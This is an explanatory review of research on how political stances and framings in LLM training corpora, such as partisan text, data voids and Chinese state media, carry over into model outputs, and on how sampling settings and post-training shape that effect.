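On all eight issues, more documents take the position that Ceron and colleagues classify as left-leaning than oppose it, but the margin varies greatly. Documents in favour of environmental protection outnumber those against by nearly four to one in RefinedWeb, while the two sides on migration are almost even. A corpus's overall left lean therefore gives little idea of the balance of views on migration in a model's training data.

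The migration figures are also among the more reliable. Ceron and colleagues tested language models for this task on 200 hand-labelled documents. One model had a precision of 0.69 on law and order and 0.84 on migration, meaning that about 84 per cent of its migration labels were right, averaged across the possible answers. The test was small, since only 26 to 68 of the documents took a position on any given issue.

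Jaebeom You and colleagues reached a different result on economics in *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026). They searched C4 for text on 15 sensitive topics and had a language model judge it while playing a range of personas. C4 leaned clearly left on social topics such as abortion, gender equality and gay rights, as in the table, but was fairly balanced on economic ones. In RefinedWeb, by contrast, opponents of free-market policies outnumber supporters by almost three to one. Both corpora come from Common Crawl, so the difference probably comes more from how the two teams defined economic topics and judged the documents than from the web pages themselves.

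Ceron and colleagues found that curation changed the strength of a corpus's stances more than their direction. Although the corpora were filtered differently, the eight scores for RefinedWeb and the Pile have a correlation of 0.997, and every pair among the four pretraining corpora has a correlation of at least 0.93. Dolma 3's stances differed significantly in strength from the Pile's on five of the eight issues and from RefinedWeb's on four. The example answers used in post-training took significantly stronger stances than the pretraining corpora on five issues, including migration.

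Filters may matter more than this suggests, because they can change which sources represent a political side without changing that side's share of the text. An earlier version of the study, which covered the corpora of OLMo 2, recorded the most common sources of political text. Established news outlets supplied 11 per cent of left-leaning documents in the main corpus and 14 per cent in the more selective one, but their share of right-leaning documents fell from 7 per cent to 1 per cent. Almost all the right-leaning documents in the selective corpus came from blogs, and other prominent sources included Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research, both fundamentalist Christian sites. Ceron and colleagues described the right-wing sources overall as more extreme and more narrowly focused than the left-wing ones. A model trained on such a corpus could reproduce an extreme frame because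 the filter had removed most of the moderate versions of it.

### How closely models match their data

Ceron and colleagues measured the models' stances by asking them to respond to policy statements from seven European countries' voting advice applications, which are online quizzes that match voters with parties. They compared each model's stances on the eight issues with those in its training data. The correlation averaged 0.88, so the policies that models supported most strongly tended to be the ones their data supported most strongly. Pythia was the exception, with a weak correlation. Its corpus is unlikely to be the reason, because the Pile's stances are almost identical to RefinedWeb's. An older model that answers such questions inconsistently would produce a weak correlation whatever it had learned.

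The best evidence that pretraining is responsible for the lean comes from base models. In the earlier version of the study, OLMo 2's base model mostly leaned the same way as the assistants the Allen Institute later made from it, though less strongly. Post-training cannot explain a lean that already existed. Ceron and colleagues could not tell whether post-training strengthened the lean or only made the answers more consistent.

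However, a correlation over eight issues is imprecise. For a correlation of 0.88, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.98. The corpora are also so alike that a model which matches one will match them all. The result therefore cannot show that a model follows its own corpus rather than opinions common across the English-language web. Ceron and colleagues describe their findings as correlational, not causal.

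The correlation also does not show whether a model copies the skews in its training data or exaggerates them. If a model's stances were all 1.5 times as strong as those in RefinedWeb, it would score 0.88 on environmental protection instead of 0.59, and −0.73 on free markets instead of −0.49, but its correlation with RefinedWeb would still be a perfect 1. A model that halved every skew would also have a correlation of 1. Comparing the raw scores would not reveal the difference either, because the corpus scores are based on counts of documents and the model scores on answers to a quiz.

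Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used more data points and narrower questions. They took 32 Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty, for which a survey had already recorded Americans' opinions of the decisions. For each case, they searched five public corpora for keywords. The search for a case about execution by lethal injection, for example, found 206 documents in Dolma, the training corpus of the first OLMo. A language model then rated each document from 1 (strongly against the Court's decision) to 5 (strongly in favour). Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with human ratings of 80 documents, so they were informative but far from exact.

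Xu and colleagues then put each case to eight models 30 times and recorded how often each model sided with the Court. The answers of two versions of OLMo correlated with Dolma at 0.57 and 0.63. Squaring these suggests the corpus accounts for about a third to two-fifths of the variation in the models' answers, much less than the correlation of 0.88 that Ceron and colleagues found would imply. Some of the difference is probably noise, which averages out over thousands of documents on a broad issue but not over 200 on a single case.

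The OLMo models matched Dolma significantly better than they matched the survey's Democrats, Republicans or general public. Results for other models were less clear. Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama, a public approximation of its training data, and 0.48 with Democrats, but the difference could easily be due to chance. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, had no significant correlation with the corpora closest to its own training data. GPT-4o matched three public corpora better than it matched any group of people, although OpenAI has not disclosed what it was trained on. A model can match a corpus without having been trained on it, as with the nearly identical corpora that Ceron and colleagues studied.

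Keyword searches can also skew the sample when the keywords are themselves contested. A search for "death tax" will mostly find text by people who oppose the tax, and a search for "estate tax" will find a different mix of views. To check their method, Xu and colleagues repeatedly left out 20 per cent of the documents they had found, and the results barely changed. This shows that no small group of documents drove the findings, but it does not test what different keywords would have found.

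All three studies measure the positions documents take, which need not match their labels or frames. None counts how often a frame appears with a particular term. The earlier version of Ceron and colleagues' study came closest, using a language model to summarise groups of documents on the same topic. On climate change, right-leaning documents stressed economic stability and national sovereignty, while left-leaning ones stressed urgency and scientific authority. These summaries show that the corpus contains rival frames, but not how common each is.

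## How next-word prediction selects one frame over another

Even a complete count of the frames in a corpus would not be enough to predict what a model writes, because the wording of the prompt and the method for picking words from the model's probabilities can also affect the output.

### Why pretraining rewards accurate proportions

Suppose that one run of words appears many times in a corpus, and that the next word is "illegal" 60 per cent of the time and "undocumented" the other 40 per cent. Let q be the probability that the model assigns to "illegal". At each occurrence, the model incurs a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The average penalty is

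−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

which is lowest, at 0.673, when q is exactly 0.6. If the model exaggerated the majority by setting q to 0.9, the average would rise to 0.984, because each "undocumented" would cost 2.3. Pretraining therefore discourages exaggeration. As Mattei and Loureiro (2026) note in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, meaning that words with a predicted probability of 60 per cent come next about 60 per cent of the time. They add that later training by reinforcement learning can spoil this.

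### A corpus as a mixture of writers

Most prompts never appear word for word in the corpus, so there is no exact count to match. One way to work out what a well-fitted model should do is to treat the corpus as the work of several communities of writers, each with its own habits. Then

P(frame | prompt) = Σ P(community | prompt) × P(frame | community)

where P(community | prompt) is the probability that text like the prompt came from a given community, P(frame | community) is how often that community uses the frame, and Σ means adding up over all the communities.

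This idealisation assumes that the prompt affects the frame only by indicating who probably wrote it, which does not hold for mockery or quotation.

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that to predict the next word, language models form rough internal estimates of what the writer believes and wants. Andreas illustrated this with an invented encyclopedia of 10,000 articles. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both, even where the two sets contradicted each other. Each article listed ten statements that its author believed, without identifying the author.

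Andreas trained a small network on these articles and had it write new ones. Of the new articles, 31 per cent fitted the first type of author, 33 per cent the second, and 36 per cent only the third, which almost exactly matched the mixture in the training articles. Halfway through an article, a simple probe could identify the author's type from the network's internal numbers with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set the starting numbers to the average for the first type, 89 per cent of the output fitted that type.

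Andreas also cites an experiment on real text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One of its 4,096 internal units turned out to track whether a review was favourable, and predicted ratings with 92 per cent accuracy. Setting that unit to a high or low value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

Neither experiment involved politics, and Andreas calls the general account a simplification. Real corpora include computer-generated text, and models from 2022 still contradicted themselves within a passage in ways a single coherent author would not.

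### What a contested term gives away

Suppose side L writes 60 per cent of a corpus and side R writes 40 per cent. L's writers use a contested term once per 20,000 words, and R's use it once per 1,000. In every million words, L writes 600,000 and uses the term 30 times, while R writes 400,000 and uses it 400 times. R writes less of the corpus but supplies 400 of the 430 uses, or 93 per cent.

Suppose also that 90 per cent of R's passages on the subject frame it as lawbreaking, compared with 30 per cent of L's. If a prompt gives no hint of its writer's side, the probability of the lawbreaking frame is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 54 per cent. If the prompt contains the term, the probability is 0.93 × 0.9 + 0.07 × 0.3, or 86 per cent. That is also the frame's share among passages that use the term, so a model that produced the frame at that rate would not be exaggerating the pattern in its training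 data.

The twenty-fold difference in usage matters much more here than how much of the corpus each side wrote. L would have to write over 95 per cent of the corpus before the term became more likely to come from L. The largest left-to-right ratio that Ceron and colleagues found in pretraining data was only 2.55 to one. At that ratio, if documents were of similar length, a term that the right used twenty times as often would still come from the right 89 per cent of the time. The leftward lean of these corpora would therefore do little to stop a right-wing term from bringing up right-wing frames.

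Other words in the prompt also affect the odds. Suppose the prompt also contains an unrelated phrase that L uses ten times as often as R. The odds that R wrote the prompt then fall from about 13:1 to 1.3:1, a probability of 57 per cent.

Actual political terms can be just as revealing of a speaker's party. In the congressional speeches that Gentzkow and Shapiro analysed, Republicans accounted for 91 per cent of the uses of "death tax". To show that models respond to this clue, researchers need a different experiment, in which they swap the terms in otherwise identical prompts.

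A model's own words can also supply the clue. Andreas points out that a model does not start an answer committed to any set of beliefs, and that information about the supposed writer builds up as the model produces each word. If the model happens to write "illegal immigrant" early in its answer to a neutral prompt, R becomes the likely writer, and the rest of the answer will tend to use R's frames.

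### Extreme frames and data voids

The same arithmetic applies within a side. Suppose extreme writers produce a tenth of R's text and use a term ten times as often as everyone else in R. Their weight is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the others' weight is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the extreme writers supply 1/1.9, or about 53 per cent, of R's uses of the term. The table shows how that share changes with the difference in usage.

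| How often the extreme tenth uses the term, relative to the rest of its side | Its share of the side's uses |
|---|---|
| Equally often | 10% |
| 3 times as often | 25% |
| 10 times as often | 53% |
| 30 times as often | 77% |
| 100 times as often | 92% |

In the earlier example, these writers would produce 4 per cent of the corpus but 49 per cent of the passages that contain the term. A model prompted with the term could then use an extreme frame about half the time, even without exaggerating how common such frames are in those passages.

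This only works for terms that moderate people avoid. "Illegal immigrant" is a poor candidate because ordinary journalism has used the phrase so often that the fringe could account for only a small share of its uses.

Research on search engines offers better candidates. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) uses its title to describe search terms with limited, non-existent or deeply problematic relevant material. Its best-known example is "black on white crime". Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, wrote that he had typed the phrase into Google and that the first site he came to belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group. Golebiewski and boyd explain that almost nobody outside white supremacist communities made websites using those words. News coverage of the murders later filled the void, and white nationalists moved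 to a new phrase, "white victims of crimes by blacks".

In a later version of the report, Golebiewski and boyd list five kinds of void. One consists of new terms that manipulators invent, surround with their own material and then push into the news. Another consists of outdated terms that people still search for after most writers have dropped them. A style rule like the AP's could help create the second kind. If the moderate nine tenths of R halved their use of the term, the extreme tenth would be using it twenty times as often as the rest, and its share of R's uses would rise from 53 to 69 per cent.

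Neither version of the report tested language models, and the comparison is imperfect. A search engine ranks pages when someone searches, whereas a model learns from its whole corpus beforehand, and post-training may teach it to avoid an extreme frame. Chatbots that search the web face the original problem more directly. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) cites a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review that attributed chatbots' references to Kremlin disinformation to gaps in the available information rather than deliberate manipulation. To test the idea on training data, researchers would have to count who uses a fringe phrase in a public corpus and then prompt a model trained on it.

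### How temperature changes the split

The calculations so far give the model's probabilities. The sampling procedure then turns them into words, and most systems let users or developers adjust it with a setting called temperature, T. The software raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability of word i = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities don't change. At 0.5, the software squares each probability, so 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16. Dividing each by their total, 0.52, turns a 60/40 split into 69/31. As the temperature approaches zero, the split approaches 100/0, which amounts to always choosing the more likely word (greedy decoding). A temperature of 2 narrows the split to 55/45.

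Mattei and Loureiro note that temperature never changes how words rank by probability. Lowering it therefore makes the model favor the more probable term even more. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable word, would turn even a 51/49 split between two terms into 100/0.

Low temperatures make rare frames rarer. Suppose the next word has a 57 per cent chance of suggesting ordinary lawbreaking, a 40 per cent chance of suggesting missing papers and a 3 per cent chance of suggesting an invasion. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of the invasion word falls to 0.2 per cent. Top-p sampling, another common procedure, keeps only the most likely words, up to a chosen total probability. With a total of 0.9, it would remove the invasion word. Low temperatures favour an extreme frame only where it is already the most common one, as in a data void. If 77 per cent of the uses of a phrase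 carried an extreme frame, a temperature of 0.5 could raise that frame's share of the output to 92 per cent.

### Why sharpening words need not sharpen frames

So far, each frame has had only one word. But temperature acts on words, and a frame can start with any of several. Suppose the lawbreaking frame still has a total probability of 60 per cent, split equally among "illegal", "unlawful" and "criminal", while the missing-papers frame always starts with "undocumented".

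| Opening words | Lawbreaking / missing papers at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for each frame | 60/40 | 69/31 | 100/0 |
| Three words for lawbreaking, one for missing papers | 60/40 | 43/57 | 0/100 |

In the second case, greedy choice always picks the minority frame, because "undocumented" is the most likely single word. At low temperatures, a political side that gets its members to repeat one phrase, as Republicans did with "death tax", would therefore have an advantage over a side whose members each use their own words.

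Variation later in the answer has a different effect. Suppose each frame again has one opening word, but the missing-papers frame always continues with the same stock sentence, while the lawbreaking frame continues with any of six equally likely sentences. The stock answer has a probability of 40 per cent, and each lawbreaking answer has 10 per cent. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 word by word still gives a 69/31 split in favour of lawbreaking, because the opening word decides the frame. But squaring the probabilities of whole answers gives 0.16 for the stock answer and 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 for the six lawbreaking answers combined, which is a 73/27 split in favour of missing papers.

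Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that sharpening whole answers generally differs from sharpening word by word. Sharpening whole answers favours openings that lead to a few very likely continuations, while word-by-word sharpening favours openings that lead to many less likely ones. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) calls the word-by-word method "myopic" and proposes extra training that lets a model sharpen whole sequences instead. Mattei and Loureiro argue that, contrary to common belief, raising the temperature need not make whole texts more diverse, even though it increases uncertainty about each word.

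These results are mathematical, so they apply to political text like any other text. But they don't give the number of wordings each real frame has, and without that number, a 60/40 count isn't enough to predict which frame a low temperature will favour.

### How varied model output is in practice

Experiments have found that assistants' answers vary much less than one would expect from the temperature alone. For *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer A with 70 per cent probability and B with 30 per cent. They repeated the request 200 times at a temperature of 1, and the model answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. Yet when they asked it to describe the distribution in a single answer, it correctly gave 70 and 30.

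Users could not have fixed this by raising the temperature. On some of the tests, the leading answer was so far ahead that restoring a 70/30 split would have taken a temperature of about 17, and the maximum allowed was 2.

Much of the problem appears to come from post-training. Jang and colleagues gave five such tasks to three base models and to the assistants made from them. They measured each model's error as the share of its answers that would have to change to match the target. The average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen 2.5. In OLMo 2, it rose at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.44 in the final one. There were exceptions. For example, the Llama assistant came within 0.02 of a 70/30 target, while its base model missed by 0.15. Following an instruction to be random is a different task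 from continuing text, so a model could fail these tests and still reproduce the proportions it had learned.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, came closer to comparing output with training data. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name a US state 100 times, it answered "California" 95 times. They then used verbalized sampling, which asks for several answers at once, each with its probability. "California" fell to 5 of 100 answers, and the number of different states rose from 2 to 20.

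To see which method better reflected what the models had learned, the researchers used web text from RedPajama to estimate how often each state should come up. They measured the gap between these estimates and the models' answers using KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For GPT-4.1, it was 0.54 with direct questions and 0.14 when the model listed states with their probabilities. For Claude 4 Sonnet, it fell from 0.76 to 0.15. This suggests that the models had learned roughly how common each answer was but gave the most common ones too often when answering one at a time. The test covered only one harmless question, and neither company has disclosed whether its training data resembles RedPajama.

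Asking for many answers may matter more for variety than asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers, without probabilities, produced about as much variety. In the test with US states, however, asking for probabilities did help match the corpus. A plain list names each state once, so it cannot show that some are more common than others, and its mismatch with RedPajama was 0.44.

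Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of variety partly to the people who judge answers during post-training, who tend to prefer familiar text even when two answers are equally correct. Training on their preferences is like lowering a temperature applied to whole answers, so it would favour the stock sentence in the earlier example. In the Tulu 3 models, a diversity score based on differences in meaning fell from 22.5 per cent in the base model to 5.3 per cent after preference training.

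Post-training can also add new patterns. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's stock story about a lighthouse and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' output is too varied rather than too narrow compared with the human text it should match, depending on the model and the dataset.

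The largest study of open-ended questions is *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They collected 50 answers to each of 100 real user requests from each of 25 models, at a temperature of 1 with top-p sampling. They converted the answers into vectors and scored how similar they were. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

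In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object to that comparison because any two answers to the same request share a subject and a format, which raises their similarity. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains, but it is smaller than it first looked. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests.

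Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the study's main example, a request for a metaphor about time. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent compared time to a river, 18.4 per cent compared it to a sculptor, and the rest used various rarer comparisons. Nobody counted how often human writers compare time to a river, so although the models appear to exaggerate a dominant frame, they may be repeating a cliché only as often as people do.

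In the experiment closest to politics, Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 questions from Pew opinion surveys while playing people with a stated race, sex, age, education, income and party. In a smaller test, they put the same question to the same persona 50 times, and in 57 per cent of cases the answer never changed. Across all 100 questions, the personas' combined answers had an error of 0.46 against the real survey results, compared with 0.22 when the model estimated the public's answers directly.

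Real people who share all six characteristics still disagree, and the personas mostly failed to reproduce that disagreement. The questions were multiple choice, so they tested stances, not the labels or frames a model would choose in its own words. If the same is true of labels, a model playing a Republican would write "illegal immigrant" every time, although some Republicans say "undocumented".

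## What happens when the training text changes

Ceron and colleagues found that models tend to favour the policies their training documents favour, but the corpora they compared were so alike that they could not trace a model's views to any particular text. Researchers can test the link more directly by training two copies of a model on different text, keeping everything else the same, and asking both copies the same questions. Any difference in the answers beyond chance must then come from the text.

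Ideally, researchers would train many large models from scratch, each on a different mix of text, but few research groups could afford that. Instead, they use continued pretraining, which means training an existing model further on added text. This shows the direction in which a kind of text shifts a model, but it is a poor guide to how far the same text would shift a model as part of an ordinary corpus, because text seen late in training tends to have more influence than text seen early. It also cannot show how a model would behave if its developers had left that kind of text out from the start.

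Training on almost any additional text will change a model a little, so these experiments need comparison texts. A model that becomes more conservative after training on conservative news might have changed in the same way after training on any news.

### Partisan news and Reddit

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran an influential early experiment of this kind. They built six corpora of similar size, with left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news outlets and from Reddit. They sorted the news by political ratings from the company AllSides and the Reddit text by existing lists of partisan forums, with non-political forums as the centre. They also removed text that a classifier flagged as hateful, to avoid creating hateful models.

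They then trained copies of two small models from 2019 on each corpus: GPT-2, which generates text, and RoBERTa, which fills in missing words. Feng and colleagues measured the models' politics with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements. It produces an economic score from left to right and a social score from liberal to conservative, each between −10 and 10. GPT-2 wrote a response to each statement, and a program judged whether the response agreed with it. RoBERTa filled in the verb in "I ___ with this statement", and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to words such as "agree" and "disagree".

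The models generally moved left when trained on left-leaning text and right when trained on right-leaning text. Left-leaning Reddit posts shifted RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most of the changes were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.61, while news changed them by 0.64 and 0.90. Feng and colleagues suggest that this is because Reddit users argue more about social issues and news outlets report more on the economy.

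Feng and colleagues also divided each corpus at 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump became president, and trained separate copies on the earlier and later halves. In most cases, the later text left the model further from the political centre. In one exception, RoBERTa ended up further left on economics after training on later posts from right-leaning Reddit forums than after training on earlier ones. The researchers tentatively attribute this to anti-establishment feeling on the right.

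They also tried to produce an extremely partisan model by training RoBERTa on a larger amount of partisan text, with more passes through it. Its economic score stayed near the centre, and its social score changed but did not approach 10 or −10. This is some evidence against the idea that partisan text drives a model steadily towards the extreme. However, the corpora contained little extreme material, since they came from established outlets and the hate-speech filter had removed some of the harshest posts.

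Feng and colleagues show that training on partisan text shifts a model's political slant. They describe the models as reinforcing the polarisation in their training data, but they did not measure the corpora on the political compass, so they could not tell whether the models copied, exaggerated or weakened the slant of the text.

The added text also affected tasks that do not involve stating an opinion. Feng and colleagues trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, using the same labelled examples for each. On hate speech against LGBTQ+ people, the two left-trained models scored 90.0 and 90.2 out of 100, and the two right-trained models scored 88.4 and 88.9. On hate speech against white people, the right-trained models did slightly better. On hate speech against men, the model trained on right-leaning news scored highest and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts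 scored lowest, so there was no consistent difference between left and right.

In a test of misinformation detection, models tended to be stricter with outlets of the opposite political leaning. Both right-trained models failed to flag a false item about Trump's claims of record crime, and both left-trained models failed to flag a false item about Bernie Sanders's comments on water prices in Flint, Michigan. A company that built a content filter on one such model could therefore introduce a political bias, even if the model never generated political text. Combining the partisan models raised the score to 90.9, from 88.6 for the best single model.

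### "Democracy" in two encyclopedias

The political compass measures stances, so it is little help in studying how a model represents a word whose meaning is disputed. Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts studied this in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021). They trained one set of word vectors on Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia that operates under Chinese censorship, and another on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which the Chinese government blocks. They compared how close political words were to adjectives and other evaluative words in each set.

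In the Wikipedia vectors, "democracy" was closer to positive words such as "stability", while in the Baidu Baike vectors it was closer to "chaos". Words for freedom, equality and collective action also had different associations in the two sets. The differences carried over into programs that used the vectors to judge whether news headlines were positive or negative, even when the researchers trained those programs on the same headlines.

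The two encyclopedias differ in ways other than censorship, such as who writes for them and which subjects they cover. The comparison therefore shows that changing the corpus changes the associations of "democracy", but it cannot show how much of the change is due to censorship. It also used word vectors, which do not answer questions. Yang, Roberts and five other researchers later ran a much larger set of studies to find out whether government control of text affects what a model tells its users.

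### Official wording in training data

Chinese newspapers often print articles that the central government has scripted. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with 530,694 articles that earlier research had traced to such scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They call all of this material "state-coordinated media".

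The researchers looked for this material in the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training corpus drawn from Common Crawl. A program compared the five-word sequences in each document with those in the state-coordinated articles, and counted a match if the similarity score was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that in 86 per cent of the pairs, one text had copied the other or both had copied a shared source. The other assistant put the figure at 95 per cent.

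About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese text. The rate was far higher in documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate. A question about Chinese politics is most like the political documents, so the overall rate understates how much of the relevant text contains official wording.

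Removing government websites from the corpus would not solve this. Only about 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, and the ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer. Most matches were also partial. Some web pages combine several unrelated items, and some writers repeat standard official phrases without reprinting an article. The match rate measures how far official wording has spread, not what share of the corpus consists of official articles. For comparison, the same method matched 0.13 per cent of the documents to Chinese Wikipedia, a collection of similar size.

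OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models had memorised official phrases. They selected 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase, set the temperature to zero and checked whether it produced a close copy of the rest. The five models, all versions of GPT or Claude, completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the official phrases. These rates were at least as high as those for the ordinary phrases.

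A model might complete a slogan correctly because there is only one obvious way to finish it. To check for this, Waight and colleagues counted how the opening words continued elsewhere in CulturaX. Only 6 per cent of the official openings always continued the same way, compared with 44 per cent of the ordinary ones. The official phrases were harder to guess, so memorisation is the more likely explanation. But a model that can complete a slogan will not necessarily use it when answering a question, and testing that required an experiment.

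### Adding scripted news to a model

For the experiment, Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, a model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. Meta had trained it on very little Chinese text, so it had probably seen almost no Chinese state media. The researchers trained separate copies on three kinds of Chinese text:

- scripted news articles
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
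- general web text from CulturaX, matched by length, with documents resembling state-coordinated media removed

The second group is the most important control. If the scripted articles had an effect only because they were Chinese news about politics, the other newspaper articles should have had the same effect. However, the articles were only roughly matched by topic, because the categories were as broad as "local politics".

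The researchers saved a copy of each model after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. They gave every copy the same short post-training, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions. They asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a version of Llama 2 that had received the post-training but no added Chinese text, and chose the answer more favourable to China.

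After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent if the added text had made no difference. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. Part of the shift therefore came from training on Chinese text of any kind, and the scripted news increased it further.

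Waight and colleagues illustrate the change with the question "Is China an autocracy?" The table summarises the answers, which they translated from Chinese. Each of the three retrained models had received 64,000 examples.

| Added text | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| General web text | Yes, with a government led by the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it is a unitary socialist state with a hybrid political system |
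| Scripted news | No, it is a democratic country whose socialist system fully reflects "people's democracy" |

The last answer rejects the word "autocracy" and applies "democracy" to a system without competitive elections for national power, which is the kind of dispute over meaning that Gallie described.

Some questions produced a less orderly progression. When Waight and colleagues asked whether local elections in China were fair and just, the original model answered that they were to a certain extent. The copy trained on general web text called them fair and wrongly described China's electoral system as multi-party. The copy trained on other state-controlled news also called them fair but listed several problems. The copy trained on scripted news praised the government's commitment to fair elections and mentioned no problems.

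The effect was strongest when the questions were in Chinese. It also appeared in other languages, especially Japanese, which shares many written characters, and therefore many tokens, with Chinese. It was weaker in Korean and weaker still in languages such as Spanish and Russian. Answers about other countries changed much less than answers about China, so the training had not simply made the model more positive about everything.

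Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and reached the same conclusions. Scripted news also had the largest effect again when they rated each answer on its own instead of against the original model's answer. However, the added text had a smaller effect when they translated the post-training examples into Chinese. A commercial developer that does extensive post-training in Chinese might therefore weaken the influence of state media without removing any of it from the corpus.

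The size of the effect is harder to apply to commercial systems. Each training example contained at most 512 tokens, so the first 6,400 examples came to no more than 3.3 million tokens, compared with trillions in a modern corpus. They may have had such a large effect partly because they came last in training and because Llama 2 had been trained on so little other Chinese text. Waight and colleagues say they do not know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training, and present it as evidence of a plausible mechanism.

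The 80 per cent figure counts how often an answer was more favourable, even if only slightly, so it also does not mean that the model exaggerated its training data. To distinguish copying from exaggeration, researchers would need to add text with a known mix of frames to the training data, such as 60 per cent calling China a democracy and 40 per cent calling it an autocracy. They could then vary the mix and count the frames in the answers. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Waight and colleagues did this.

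### The same question in two languages

Researchers outside OpenAI and Anthropic cannot retrain GPT or Claude, but they can change the language of a question. If a model's answers in Chinese depend mainly on Chinese text, Chinese state media should affect those answers more than it affects the model's answers in English.

Waight and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair without being shown which had originally been in Chinese. They chose the answer originally in Chinese 75.3 per cent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 per cent of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries. Within that second group, some questions produced more favourable answers in Chinese and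 others in English.

The researchers then used language models as judges to test more systems. Larger models had larger gaps between the languages. On questions about China, the judge chose the Chinese-language answer 73 per cent of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84 per cent for GPT-4o. For Claude 3, the figures were 69 per cent for Sonnet and 88 per cent for the larger Opus. Some models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but the results for the United States and Britain showed no clear pattern.

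Because questions written by researchers might not resemble those that people ask, Waight and colleagues repeated the test with 822 questions that ChatGPT users had asked in Chinese and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The answers were again more favourable in Chinese. The researchers estimated that only about 1.7 per cent of the Chinese-language conversations in their ChatGPT dataset began with a request about Chinese politics. Nearly half of the political requests they examined were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a work document, so the model's framing may reach people who never use a chatbot.

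Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, found that the language of a question can change a model's position on disputes between other countries. They asked nine models about 24 political issues. Seven of the issues involved countries with different languages, and seven of the models could answer the translated questions. In 36.7 per cent of cases (18 of the 49 combinations of model and issue), the model's position reversed between the two sides' languages. GPT-4o-mini, for example, supported Greece's position on the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and Turkey's when asked in Turkish.

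Some of these reversals may be random. Alali and colleagues asked each question in only three wordings per language, at a temperature of 0.9, and several models changed sides between wordings even in English. On the Kashmir dispute, eight of the nine models departed from their majority position at least once. The researchers suggest that the models draw on each country's own account of a dispute, but they did not examine training data. Translation errors or differences in post-training between languages could also contribute.

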